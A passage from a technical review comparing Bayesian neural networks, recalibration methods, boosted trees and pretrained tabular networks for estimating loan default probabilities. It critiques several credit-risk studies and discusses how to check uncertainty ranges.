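In the group with 2 defaults among 100 borrowers, the log-odds are the only weight, and the slope of $M$ is $100p-2$. A trajectory starts at the peak with a momentum of 1.2 and takes two leapfrog steps of size 0.5. The log-odds move from −3.89 to −3.29 and then to −3.09, so the PD rises from 2.0% to 4.4%. The energy increases by 0.13, so the move has an 88% probability of passing the acceptance test.

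The acceptance formula in Mbuvha and colleagues' pseudo-code omits the momentum term and compares only the posterior heights. In the example, it would give an acceptance probability of 44% instead of 88%. A program that used this formula with accurate leapfrog steps would sample the square of the posterior, as if the lender had entered every loan twice, and would understate $s$ by about 30%. Anyone reusing the pseudo-code would need to restore the momentum term.

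HMC requires a lot of computation because every leapfrog step needs the gradient over all the loans. A thousand draws with 100 steps each require 100,000 passes through the records. For 21,000 loans and 126 weights, this takes minutes on a modern processor. In *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) call the computation prohibitive for large datasets. They also tried computing each trajectory from a small random batch of data and running the acceptance test on the full dataset. This preserves the correct distribution, but the batch's loss landscape differs so much from the full dataset's that only very short trajectories pass the test.

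The acceptance test guarantees samples from the posterior only if the run is long enough. A short run can stay near one of the posterior's peaks, so users start several runs from different weights and check that the resulting default probabilities agree.

### Variational inference

Variational inference turns sampling into ordinary optimization. The user chooses a family of simple distributions $q$ over the weights and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, set this out for yes-or-no outcomes and applied it to 20 small datasets, two of them about credit. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln q(\mathbf{w})-\ln P(\mathbf{w}\mid\text{loan data})$ over draws from $q$. It equals the logarithm of the evidence minus a quantity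 called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln P(\text{loan data}\mid\mathbf{w})+\ln P(\mathbf{w})-\ln q(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

The evidence does not depend on $q$, so maximizing the ELBO minimizes the divergence. Every term in the ELBO is easy to compute for a given $\mathbf{w}$.

The remaining difficulty is that changing $q$ also changes which weights come up in the average. The reparametrization trick solves this by drawing the randomness separately. Borgohain and colleagues write

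$$\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{B}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{D}\boldsymbol{\eta}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ and $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ contain standard normal numbers. The program draws these numbers once per update, computes how the ELBO would change with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{D}$, and adjusts all three. Here $\mathbf{D}$ is diagonal and $\mathbf{B}$ has only a few columns, which capture the main correlations between weights. An update costs about as much as in ordinary training, although Borgohain and colleagues allowed their BNNs roughly twice as many passes through the data as their ordinary networks.

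For the group with 2 defaults among 100 borrowers, let $q$ be normal, so that the log-odds are $\mu+sz$. At the maximum, the derivative of the ELBO with respect to $\mu$ is zero, so the average of $2-100p$ over $q$ is zero and the mean PD is exactly 2.0%. The best normal curve has an $s$ of 0.72 and is centred on −4.14 instead of the peak at −3.89. Its central 90% runs from 0.5% to 5.0%. This range is much closer to the exact answer than the one from the normal approximation around the peak, even though both use a normal curve. The same argument applies to a network if the constant $b$ in its log-odds has a flat prior, as in the setup of Borgohain and colleagues. The mean PD, averaged over the training loans, then equals the observed default rate.

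Variational inference tends to make the distribution too narrow. The divergence penalizes $q$ heavily for including implausible weights but only lightly for omitting plausible ones, so $q$ tends to settle inside a single peak. The simplest version, which treats all weights as independent, can also hide the extra uncertainty about unusual applicants. In the earlier example with weights for income and credit limit, $s$ was 0.3 for the applicant who was high on both and 1 for the one with a high income and a low limit. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.08, which makes $s$ about 0.4 for both applicants. A single column in $\mathbf{B}$ would restore the correct figures.

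### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to ordinary training so that the weights keep wandering around the posterior instead of settling at its peak. Each update uses a random mini-batch of $n$ loans out of $N$. The formula, which The Typical Set, a statistics blog, takes from Welling and Teh (2011), is

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1}=\mathbf{w}_t+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\ln P(\mathbf{w}_t)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ln P(t_i\mid\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{w}_t)\Big)+\boldsymbol{\xi}$$

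where each component of $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is normal with a variance of $\epsilon$. SGLD skips the acceptance test, which would require a pass through all the loans.

*Bayesian probability of default models with Langevin dynamics* (Conti and Morelli, 2025) uses SGLD to estimate PDs with a Bayesian logistic regression and a BNN on four large sets of retail loans. Conti and Morelli chose SGLD because it takes little computation, and they describe it as sampling from the true posterior, which is correct only in the limit as the step size $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. Many users instead keep $\epsilon$ constant, at a value inversely proportional to the number of observations $N$. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus proved in 2018 that SGLD's samples then follow a distribution that differs significantly from the posterior when $N$ is large.

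Mini-batches add noise of their own to the noise that SGLD adds deliberately. Suppose 100,000 borrowers have the same PD of about 2%, so that the correct $s$ is 0.023, and each batch contains 100 of them. If each update closes 5% of the distance to the peak, the mini-batches contribute 25 times as much variance as the deliberate noise, and SGLD gives an $s$ of about 0.12, five times too large. Reducing the mini-batch variance to a tenth of the deliberate variance requires steps 250 times smaller. Each roughly independent draw then takes about five passes through the records.

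Zambon and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates the variance that the mini-batches contribute and adds only the noise that is still missing. It reproduced the results of HMC on a small network and remained efficient with more than a million weights. They tested it on artificial data and handwritten digits, not on loans. They also found that their networks predicted best at an intermediate "temperature", a setting that widens or narrows the whole distribution. A lender that tunes the temperature for accuracy will generally no longer be sampling from the posterior.

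### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training update to reduce overfitting. Normally, all units are active during prediction. In Monte Carlo dropout, the lender keeps dropout on during prediction, runs the same applicant through the network perhaps 100 times, and treats the resulting PDs as a distribution. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted this method in 2016 as a form of Bayesian variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout requires only one trained network.

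The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose ten hidden units each contribute −0.39 to an applicant's log-odds of −3.9, and the program scales up the remaining units to keep the average unchanged. A dropout rate of 10% gives an $s$ of 0.41, and a rate of 20% gives 0.62. For given weights, neither figure depends on how many loans the network learned from, so dropout is a poor measure of how much information the records provide about an applicant.

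A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights and data orders. The lender averages their PDs and treats the disagreement among them as parameter uncertainty. Ten networks take ten times as much computation as one.

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) asked what this disagreement measures in frequentist terms, meaning how the results would vary over repeated samples and training runs. They compared ensembles with the bootstrap, which retrains the network on randomly reweighted versions of the data. They proved that, under certain conditions, the bootstrap estimate of parameter uncertainty approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to randomness in training. To measure both, they trained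 a full ensemble on each reweighted dataset, which took up to 625 networks per task.

Training randomness contributed more uncertainty than the data in all four of Jain and Bates's tasks. The data part was 11% as large as the training part for 50,000 everyday photographs and 66% as large for 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble, which is trained on only one dataset, recovered 84% to 98% of the training part. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the Bayesian uncertainty.

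Jain and Bates's proof does not fully support this. It assumes that exactly one set of weights fits the data best. If training reliably finds those weights, every random start gives the same network. The remaining uncertainty then comes entirely from the data, and a deep ensemble does not capture it. In their experiments, most of the uncertainty comes from randomness in training, so the assumption probably fails. They acknowledge that it is doubtful for neural networks.

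In the extreme case of the group with 2 defaults among 100 borrowers, every properly trained network gives a PD of 2%, so an ensemble that varies only the random start shows no uncertainty. The bootstrap does much better. With the random weights that Jain and Bates use, the two defaulters' share of the total weight follows a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98, which is the exact posterior in the first row of the table. For a small credit network, a lender that wants an ensemble should therefore reweight the loans as well as change the random start. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would, but a larger ensemble cannot supply the missing repayment records for newly arrived freelancers.

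### Bayesian training that returns a single PD

A network sold as "Bayesian" may still give a lender only one PD per applicant. Bayesian regularization uses Bayesian theory only to set the strength of weight decay, $\alpha$. The program trains the network with a trial value of $\alpha$, computes $\mathbf{A}$, and uses it to calculate $\gamma$, the effective number of weights that the data determine. It then resets $\alpha$ to $\gamma/\sum w^2$ and repeats these steps until $\alpha$ stops changing. The final set of weights gives each applicant a single plug-in PD.

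Sariev and Germano (2020), in *Bayesian regularized artificial neural networks*, trained PD models with an improved version of this method and compared it with conventional regularization on three datasets. In their summary, they report classification accuracy and the main drivers of default (profitability, leverage and liquidity), but do not mention a distribution of PDs.

MacKay had also used this framework in 1991 to put error bars on the network's output. Finding $s$ takes little extra computation, because the program has already computed $\mathbf{A}$ and needs only the applicant's gradient $\mathbf{g}$. Mbuvha and colleagues used automatic relevance determination, which gives each input its own $\alpha$. Inputs that do not help predict default get a large $\alpha$, which shrinks their weights towards zero.

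### Pretrained tabular networks

In the newest alternative, the network's developer does the Bayesian calculation, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer generates a random rule linking inputs to outcomes, uses it to create a table of cases, hides some of the outcomes, and trains a large network to predict them from the remaining rows. After training on millions of such tables, the network can take a lender's past loans and a new applicant as input and return a PD in a single pass, without changing its weights. TabPFN, the first network of this type for tables, learned partly from tables generated by randomly drawn BNNs.

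This training produces a mean PD. Suppose each artificial table consists of 100 borrowers whose common PD is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. Among the tables with exactly two defaults, the next borrower defaults in 2.9% of cases. The network therefore minimizes its cross-entropy by predicting 2.9%, which is also the exact posterior mean under a uniform prior on the PD.

According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the latest version of TabPFN accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first version. Competing models include TabICLv2 and TabFM. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 (the previous version) had the best average results in the credit comparison by Baesens and colleagues.

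The prior is now the developer's collection of artificial tables, which the lender did not choose. Baesens and colleagues warn that accuracy and calibration can suffer if real defaults arise differently from those in the tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also links TabPFN's uncertainty to this prior.

These networks return only a mean PD. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) proposes recovering the spread by simulating future borrowers. In the group of 100, the next simulated borrower defaults with probability 3/102. If that borrower defaults, the probability for the following one is 4/103, and otherwise it is 3/103. After thousands of simulated borrowers, the default rate settles at a value that is one draw from the PD distribution. Repeating the simulation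 gives the whole distribution.

TabPFN's own predictions drift when it has to update them in this way, and each update is slow. Nagler and Rügamer therefore take only the starting prediction from TabPFN and update it with a simple formula whose step sizes depend on the number of loans and inputs. This takes seconds. But with a yes-or-no outcome, two applicants who both start at a 2% default probability would get the same spread around that estimate even if only one has a thin file, which is a serious drawback for lending. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for quantities that describe a whole population, not an individual applicant.

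Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, used TabPFN's predictions throughout. They give it the past cases one at a time and record the change $\Delta_k$ in the applicant's predicted probability after case $k$. With $n$ cases, the variance of the PD is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(p)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\Delta_k^2$$

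An applicant gets a wide distribution if their PD still changes a lot when late cases arrive. With a perfectly trained network and 2 evenly spaced defaults among 100 borrowers, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with the exact value of 1.7. If both defaults come first, it gives 1.2, so the order of the loans matters when there are few defaults.

In simulations by Fortini and colleagues with 1,000 cases, the 95% ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time or more. With 200 cases, coverage at individual points fell to 87% in one of the three settings. They could not verify that TabPFN meets the conditions their proof requires. A later section covers how the method behaves far from the data. A lender with 21,000 past loans would need 21,000 passes through the network, although one series of passes can serve many applicants.

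Other methods produce an interval directly. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) derives a set of plausible probabilities from TabPFN's outputs alone. In tests on partly artificial data, these sets were small and often contained the true probabilities. The method in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) takes a single pass to produce a confidence interval for the average outcome at given inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, that average is the PD.

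## Bayesian and point-estimate networks compared on credit data

A researcher can test whether a BNN predicts default better than an ordinary network by training the same network twice on the same loans, once to find a single set of weights and once to find a posterior over the weights. The researcher then compares the accuracy of the plug-in PDs and the mean PDs on later borrowers. The main studies on credit data each depart from this design. Some have no point-estimate network, some compare networks with different structures, and most test on borrowers from the same period as the training data.

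Averaging over the posterior can do little to improve the ranking. If every applicant's log-odds had the same standard deviation $s$, averaging would change the PDs but not their order, and the AUC would stay the same. The order changes only where $s$ differs. For example, the thin-file applicant from the earlier example, whose PD rises from 2.0% to 3.1%, overtakes a well-documented applicant whose PD rises from 2.5% to 2.6%. Such swaps are rare if few applicants have thin files.

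Calibration has more room to improve, and researchers measure it in several ways. Log-loss is the cross-entropy per borrower, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome. Both also reward good ranking. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. To compute it, the analyst sorts borrowers into bins by PD, takes the gap between the average PD and the default rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of borrowers. A model that gives every borrower the same PD can have an ECE of zero, so the ECE means little without a measure of ranking.

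### Credit card holders in Taiwan

Mbuvha and colleagues used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, with 23 inputs covering demographics, the credit limit and six months of bills and payments. They trained on a random 70% of the records and tested on the other 9,000. All three networks were Bayesian, and each had five hidden units. Two used automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives each input its own weight decay strength.

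| Network | AUC | Defaulters caught | Defaulters missed | Good customers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC without ARD | 0.708 | 934 | 1,045 | 614 |
| Normal approximation with ARD | 0.775 | 772 | 1,207 | 355 |
| HMC with ARD | 0.778 | 754 | 1,225 | 331 |

An AUC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.007 on a test set of this size, so the 0.003 gap between the two ARD networks is too small to show which method ranks borrowers better. The 0.07 gain from ARD is far larger. Mbuvha and colleagues attribute it to the suppression of noisy inputs, but their scaling may also have contributed. They scaled each input to between 0 and 1 using its minimum and maximum, so a few very large payments push almost everyone else's close to zero. The network then needs large weights to use the remaining differences, which ARD allows but a single strong penalty on all the weights does not.

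The last three columns of the table differ from the published version, whose labels cannot be right. Mbuvha and colleagues list 614, 355 and 331 "false non-defaults", meaning missed defaulters, for the three networks. Adding these to the defaulters caught gives totals of 1,548, 1,127 and 1,085 defaulters, although all three networks were tested on the same borrowers. Adding the "false defaults" instead gives 1,979 for each network, or 22% of the test set, which is also the default rate in the full dataset. The two labels therefore appear to be swapped.

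This reverses one of the paper's conclusions. HMC with ARD missed the most defaulters, 1,225 of 1,979, whereas Mbuvha and colleagues recommend it partly because they concluded that it missed slightly fewer than the normal approximation. The network with the worst AUC missed the fewest because it flagged more people. At the cut-offs used, which the paper does not state, that network would also have been the cheapest for any lender that loses more than 1.6 times as much on a missed defaulter as on a good customer turned away. With the margin of 3% and the LGD of 60% from the earlier example, the ratio is 20. Such a lender would choose a much lower cut-off, and would then probably lose less money with the ARD networks because they rank borrowers better.

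The study has no point-estimate network, so it cannot show what the posterior added. It also reports no measure of calibration and no PD interval for any card holder. Its ranking can be compared with that in *Optimizing Credit Risk Prediction for Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Machine Learning*, where LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.7785 on the Taiwanese data. LightGBM is a boosted-tree program that builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. The two studies split the data differently, but on these figures the best BNN ranked card holders about as well as a standard program that returns a single PD.

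### Relevance weights for inputs

ARD also shows which inputs matter. The prior variance of an input's weights is $1/\alpha$, so with an $\alpha$ of 100 the weights rarely exceed 0.2 in size and the input has little influence. With an $\alpha$ of 1, they can easily reach 2. Mbuvha and colleagues read the variances as measures of relevance. One month's repayment status ranked first in both ARD networks, and another month's status, the credit limit and one of the past payments also had high relevance in both. Mbuvha and colleagues date the top input to six months earlier, but in the original data it is the status for the most recent month, which is also the more natural predictor.

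*Bayesian Automatic Relevance Determination for Feature Selection in Credit Default Modelling* (2019) retrained models on only the inputs that ARD had selected. These models predicted about as well as models using inputs selected by boosted trees, and better than models using inputs selected by a random forest. ARD is therefore a reasonable way to choose inputs, though not clearly better than the methods lenders already have.

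An input's relevance weight can partly reflect its scaling, because an input squeezed into a narrow range needs large network weights to have any effect. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring months of repayment status do, the network may keep one and suppress the other. Mbuvha and colleagues suggest that ARD helps lenders meet a customer's "right to explanation". But the relevance weights describe the network as a whole, and a rejected applicant wants to know which parts of their own application led to the rejection.

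### Recalibration after training

A lender that distrusts a network's PDs can correct them without retraining the network. As *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) describes, the lender sets aside some past loans, runs them through the trained network, and fits a curve that converts its PDs into ones that match observed default rates. The lender then applies the same curve to every new applicant's PD.

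Platt scaling, the best-known method, fits two numbers, $A$ and $B$. When a lender applies it to the log-odds $a$, the corrected PD is

$$p_{\text{new}}=\text{sigmoid}(A\,a+B)$$

The constant $B$ moves all the PDs up or down, and an $A$ below 1 makes extreme ones less extreme. The fit minimizes the cross-entropy on the held-out loans. Valdenegro-Toro gives a refinement that replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With 30 defaults and 970 repayments, the targets are 31/32 and 1/972, which keeps the fit from pushing any PD to exactly 0 or 1. The target 31/32 is the posterior mean under a uniform prior after 30 successes in 30 trials.

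Many descriptions of Platt scaling apply the formula to the predicted probability instead of its log-odds, which works badly for low PDs. If the curve leaves PDs of 2% and 8% unchanged, it turns 0.2% into 1.3% and 20% into 61%. The log-odds version can leave every PD unchanged, with $A=1$ and $B=0$.

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) compared six calibration methods on a neural network. Undersampling means discarding much of the common outcome before training so that the rare one makes up more of the data. If a lender keeps every defaulter but only a tenth of the borrowers who repaid, the predicted odds of default are ten times too high, and a PD of 2% becomes 17%. Subtracting 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, from the log-odds corrects this exactly. In the study, this correction gave a Brier score of 0.0228. Platt scaling on the log-odds scored nearly the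 same, at 0.0227, while Platt scaling on the probabilities had the worst score of the six methods, at 0.0245.

Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides all log-odds by one number, so it cannot change a PD of 50%. After the undersampling above, a stated PD of 50% should become 9%, so no temperature can correct the PDs across the whole portfolio. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of customers leaving a telephone company, found a similar failure in tree models trained with extra weight on the rare outcome. In that study, Platt scaling halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models and slightly harmed one that was already well calibrated.

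Two other methods allow different curves. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated PD should never get a lower corrected one. If two groups of equal size have stated PDs of 2% and 3% but default rates of 2.6% and 2.2%, it gives both a corrected PD of 2.4%. Beta calibration, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes as a generalization of Platt scaling, fits three parameters to the probabilities and can leave well-calibrated PDs unchanged.

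All of these fits take seconds or less, but they need enough defaults. With only 10 defaults among the loans set aside, the overall level of the corrected PDs has a relative standard error of about 30%. Platt, temperature and beta scaling normally preserve the order of the applicants and so leave the AUC unchanged.

### BNNs against recalibrated networks

Borgohain and colleagues came closest to the direct test. On 20 public datasets, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of four units each, recalibrated it by three methods, and compared the results with a BNN of the same structure. The recalibrated networks had access to about 20% more data because of the cases set aside for recalibration. On the two credit datasets, the log-losses were:

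| Method | German Credit | Credit Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.525 | 0.491 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.517 | 0.438 |
| With beta calibration | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.533 | 0.898 |
| BNN | 0.566 | 0.458 |

The BNN did worst on German Credit, a set of 1,000 applicants of whom 30% were bad risks. Giving every applicant a PD of 30% produces a log loss of 0.611. The ordinary network improved on that by 0.086, and the BNN by only 0.045. The BNN may have done worse because Borgohain and colleagues chose a flat prior for the weights, which does nothing to constrain a network trained on a few hundred cases.

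On Credit Approval, the BNN beat the ordinary network and came second to Platt scaling. The test set had about 131 of the dataset's 653 applications. The log-loss gap of 0.020 per application adds up to 2.6 across the test set, and a single defaulter could produce it if one model had given a PD of 7% and the other 0.5%. The outcome in this dataset also appears to be whether the bank approved the application, not whether the customer defaulted. Isotonic regression did very poorly, probably because it gave probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1 to a few cases that turned out the other way.

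In *Deep Learning for Credit Risk Prediction*, a survey of 140 applications of neural networks, Mienye, Esenogho and Modisane (2026) warn that when models are compared on German Credit, different random splits can give materially different results, and a few influential cases can decide which model performs best. They add that such data may include only customers the lender had already accepted.

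Across all the datasets, including an artificial one, Borgohain and colleagues' BNN had the best average rank, 2.1 out of 5, ahead of beta calibration at 2.7 and the ordinary network at 2.8. Only its lead over isotonic regression was statistically significant. Much of the remaining lead comes from three datasets on which the ordinary network seems to have learned nothing. One of them contains seven equally common types of image region, and the task is to tell one type from the other six. The ordinary network's log-loss on it was 0.4101, the same as predicting a probability of one in seven for every case. The other two show the same pattern.

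The small size of the layers is a likely cause. The hidden units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If all four units in a layer do so for every case, the network returns a constant and stops learning, and recalibration cannot fix this. The BNN scored 0.012 on the image data, far better than the failed network, but a practitioner would have noticed the failure and retrained that network. Without these three datasets, the BNN's average rank is 2.3 and that of beta calibration is 2.4. This suggests that the two approaches performed about equally well, though Platt scaling did better than the BNN on both credit datasets.

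### Boosted trees and larger loan datasets

Lenders that want to rank borrowers as accurately as possible from tabular loan records often use boosted trees. According to *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026), comparative studies consistently find that boosted trees rank borrowers better than ordinary feed-forward networks when defaults are rare. A BNN should therefore be compared with boosted trees as well as with its point-estimate version.

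Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model*, tested both comparisons on home-equity credit lines from FICO, a credit scoring company. Their network is a sum of small parts that each depend on only a few inputs, so a lender can plot what each part does. The Bayesian version also samples which inputs to group together, while the point-estimate version needs the groups chosen in advance. The Bayesian version showed no visible gain in ranking. Over five random splits, its average AUC was 0.793 (standard error 0.009), compared with 0.802 (standard error 0.008) for the point-estimate version. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, also reached 0.793.

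The two BNNs in the study differed widely in calibration. The new network had an ECE of 0.036. The other, an earlier design that learns which hidden units to keep, had an ECE of 0.219 and an AUC of 0.740. Its log-loss was 0.773, worse than the 0.693 a lender would get by predicting 50% for every borrower. Excessive caution alone cannot raise log-loss above 0.693, so its PDs must have been too extreme or wrong in their overall level. The network's ECE was between 0.17 and 0.29 on the other three yes-or-no datasets. Its results show that a posterior over the weights does not guarantee calibrated PDs, although Park and colleagues report that the Bayesian models did better than the non-Bayesian ones on uncertainty measures.

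*Calibrated Credit Intelligence* (Nayak, 2026) is the only one of these studies to test its models on later borrowers. Nayak used loan applications that the lender Home Credit had released for a public competition, training the models on earlier weeks and testing them on later ones. In the table, TabNet is a point-estimate network designed for tabular data, and the combined model averages the BNN's predictions with those of boosted trees trained under a fairness constraint.

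| Model | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| TabNet | 0.890 | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| LightGBM | 0.898 | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.899 | 0.091 | 0.021 |
| Boosted trees with fairness constraint | 0.896 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| BNN | 0.888 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Combined model, recalibrated | 0.912 | 0.087 | 0.015 |

The BNN ranked borrowers slightly worse than TabNet and clearly worse than the boosted trees. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of good customers, it caught 45.9% of defaulters, compared with 48.2% for LightGBM. The BNN tied with the fairness-constrained trees for the lowest ECE of the single models. Its ECE was 2 percentage points, 0.2 points lower than LightGBM's. On a €10,000 loan with an LGD of 60%, that difference corresponds to €12 of expected loss. The BNN's full ECE corresponds to €120, which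 equals the total expected loss on such a loan with a PD of 2%.

The Brier scores make the whole table doubtful. Predicting the average default rate $p$ for every applicant gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. About 3% of the applications in the competition's public training data ended in default, so this forecast would score 0.03, about a third of the best score in the table. Useful models would score near 0.09 only if the default rate were above 10%. Nayak may have changed the mix of borrowers, but the paper describes no such step. Until someone reproduces the figures, they are weak evidence for a difference of 0.002 in ECE.

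The success of the combined model also does not show what a posterior adds, because averaging two different kinds of model often improves the ranking, and Nayak did not try an ordinary network in place of the BNN. The combined model uses only the BNN's mean PD and the same mixing weight for every applicant, so the spread of an applicant's PD distribution does not affect the final estimate. Nayak describes temperature scaling only for the combined model, which may explain some of its lower ECE. The test of stability over time compares the combined model with two boosted-tree models, but not with the BNN alone. Nayak leaves the use of the BNN's uncertainty for manual review to future work.

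Other research does little to settle the comparison. Conti and Morelli benchmarked their BNN against other models on their four loan datasets, but their abstract reports neither figures nor which model performed best. Guo, Zhai and Jiang applied a BNN to investment decisions on peer-to-peer loans in a 2025 article in the *International Review of Financial Analysis*. Nayak cites this article for the BNN baseline.

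Trees are not reliably better calibrated either. In *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026), boosted trees and a related method had the best calibration curves, while an ordinary network and logistic regression deviated noticeably from the ideal. Yet the two tree methods had AUCs of only about 0.6, so their PDs were right on average but separated good borrowers from bad ones poorly. The strongest competition may now come from pretrained tabular networks, which led the credit comparison by Baesens and colleagues.

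The best Bayesian networks rank borrowers as well as point-estimate networks and boosted trees on some datasets and slightly worse on others, so a lender has no good reason to expect a BNN to improve ranking.

### What recalibration cannot separate

The calibration case for a BNN is also weak when the test covers all borrowers together. Platt scaling achieved a lower log-loss on both of Borgohain and colleagues' credit datasets, and it adds only two parameters to the lender's existing network. It can adjust the PDs from any model, including boosted trees, as well as the mean PD of a BNN. A lender whose only problem is that its PDs are too high, too low or too extreme should try Platt scaling first.

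Recalibration is limited because it always gives two applicants with the same stated PD the same corrected PD. Suppose that one in ten borrowers with a plug-in PD of 2% has a thin file and a true PD of 3.1%, and that the rest have a true PD of 2.1%. A perfect recalibration curve gives all of them 2.2%. This is right on average, and the ECE is zero, but the PD for thin-file borrowers is still too low by almost a third. A BNN with an accurate posterior could give the two groups different PDs.

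The lender can get some of this benefit with less effort by recalibrating thin-file borrowers separately. A sample of a thousand past loans to these borrowers would include about 31 defaults and give a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points on their default rate, just about enough to distinguish 3.1% from 2%. This estimate comes from observed defaults, whereas the increase in a BNN's mean PD depends partly on the prior and the approximation.

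Separate recalibration stops working when the lender has made almost no loans to people like the applicant. Only the BNN can then distinguish this applicant from others with the same plug-in PD, but the lender has hardly any outcomes to check its predictions against. Mbuvha, Borgohain, Park, Nayak and their colleagues measured performance over the whole test set and did not report calibration separately for thin-file borrowers, for whom a BNN and a recalibrated network would differ most.

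## Whether the spread can be trusted

A borrower either defaults or repays, and neither outcome reveals the PD. If a BNN gives a 90% range of 0.4% to 9.6% for an applicant's PD and the applicant repays, the range could still be right, far too wide or far too narrow. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about future observations from uncertainty about hidden quantities. A lender can check a forecast range for a borrower's income after a year, but can't check a range for the PD this way because the PD is never observed.

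The measures in the previous section can't show whether the spread can be trusted, because the probability of a single default depends only on the mean PD. Two BNNs with the same mean PDs get the same log-loss, Brier score and ECE, even if one gives every applicant a range ten times as wide.

### Checks against default rates

A group's default rate gives some information about the spread, because the same uncertain weights affect every borrower in the group. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans to thin-file applicants, if every PD were 3.1%, the default rate would fall between about 2.2% and 4.0% nine times in ten. A rate of 6% would therefore be strong evidence that the PDs were uncertain.

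Because the uncertainty about real applicants is only partly shared, the lender has to compute the group's range from the posterior. It runs each sampled network on all 1,000 applicants, averages the PDs within each network, and adds the effect of chance. A 90% range should miss the group's actual default rate one time in ten, so one group is weak evidence. Twenty groups would give a better test, but they are exposed to the same economy, so their ranges may all miss together. The lender also has to check that the ranges are narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 0 to 100% would always contain the actual rate.

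A more direct test needs several independent outcomes at the same PD. Two borrowers with identical records have the same PD given those records. If a BNN's distribution for thin-file applicants is right, both borrowers should default in about 22 of 10,000 such pairs, compared with about 10 if every PD were exactly 3.1%. But identical records are rare when the inputs include exact incomes and balances, and a recession would also produce extra double defaults.

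### Simulated borrowers with known PDs

A simulation avoids the obstacle because its designer knows every PD. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of three simulated worlds, one of which covers companies that may default within a year. Each company has eight factors, such as its cash buffer and its access to refinancing, and each factor has three levels. A company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer and refinancing access, plus a random adjustment, fall short of its debt service and the principal due. The sector and the business cycle change some of these terms.

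A model sees a short memo about the company, and the memo never includes the random adjustment. Harder versions also leave out the cash buffer, or both the cash buffer and the principal due. To find the exact PD, Dai and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo and lead to default, then divide by the total probability of all the hidden states that fit the memo. For one healthcare company in a contraction, the exact PD is 12.3%.

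The benchmark can therefore measure the error for each company, which is impossible with a real loan book. A model that gives every company the average default rate of 21.1% is perfectly calibrated overall, but for this company its expected log-loss is 0.026 higher than that of the true PD.

Two of the results apply to lenders' own checks. Dai and colleagues estimated calibration error from outcomes in 45 overlapping subgroups, and even the true PDs appeared miscalibrated at every sample size. A lender that searches many subgroups will therefore find apparent errors in a perfect model. Dai and colleagues also fitted distributions of PDs using several simulated outcomes per company. With few outcomes per company, a fitted distribution could match the observed default shares well and still be far from the distribution of true PDs.

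The 16 AI models in the main comparison each report one probability per case, so the benchmark has not yet tested a BNN's ranges. A lender could test them by training a BNN on the simulated outcomes and counting how often its 90% ranges contain the exact PD. Poor coverage would show that the method is faulty, but good coverage would be weaker evidence that it works for real borrowers, who do not follow the simulator's rule and usually default far less often than one time in five.

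### How much of the spread comes from the prior

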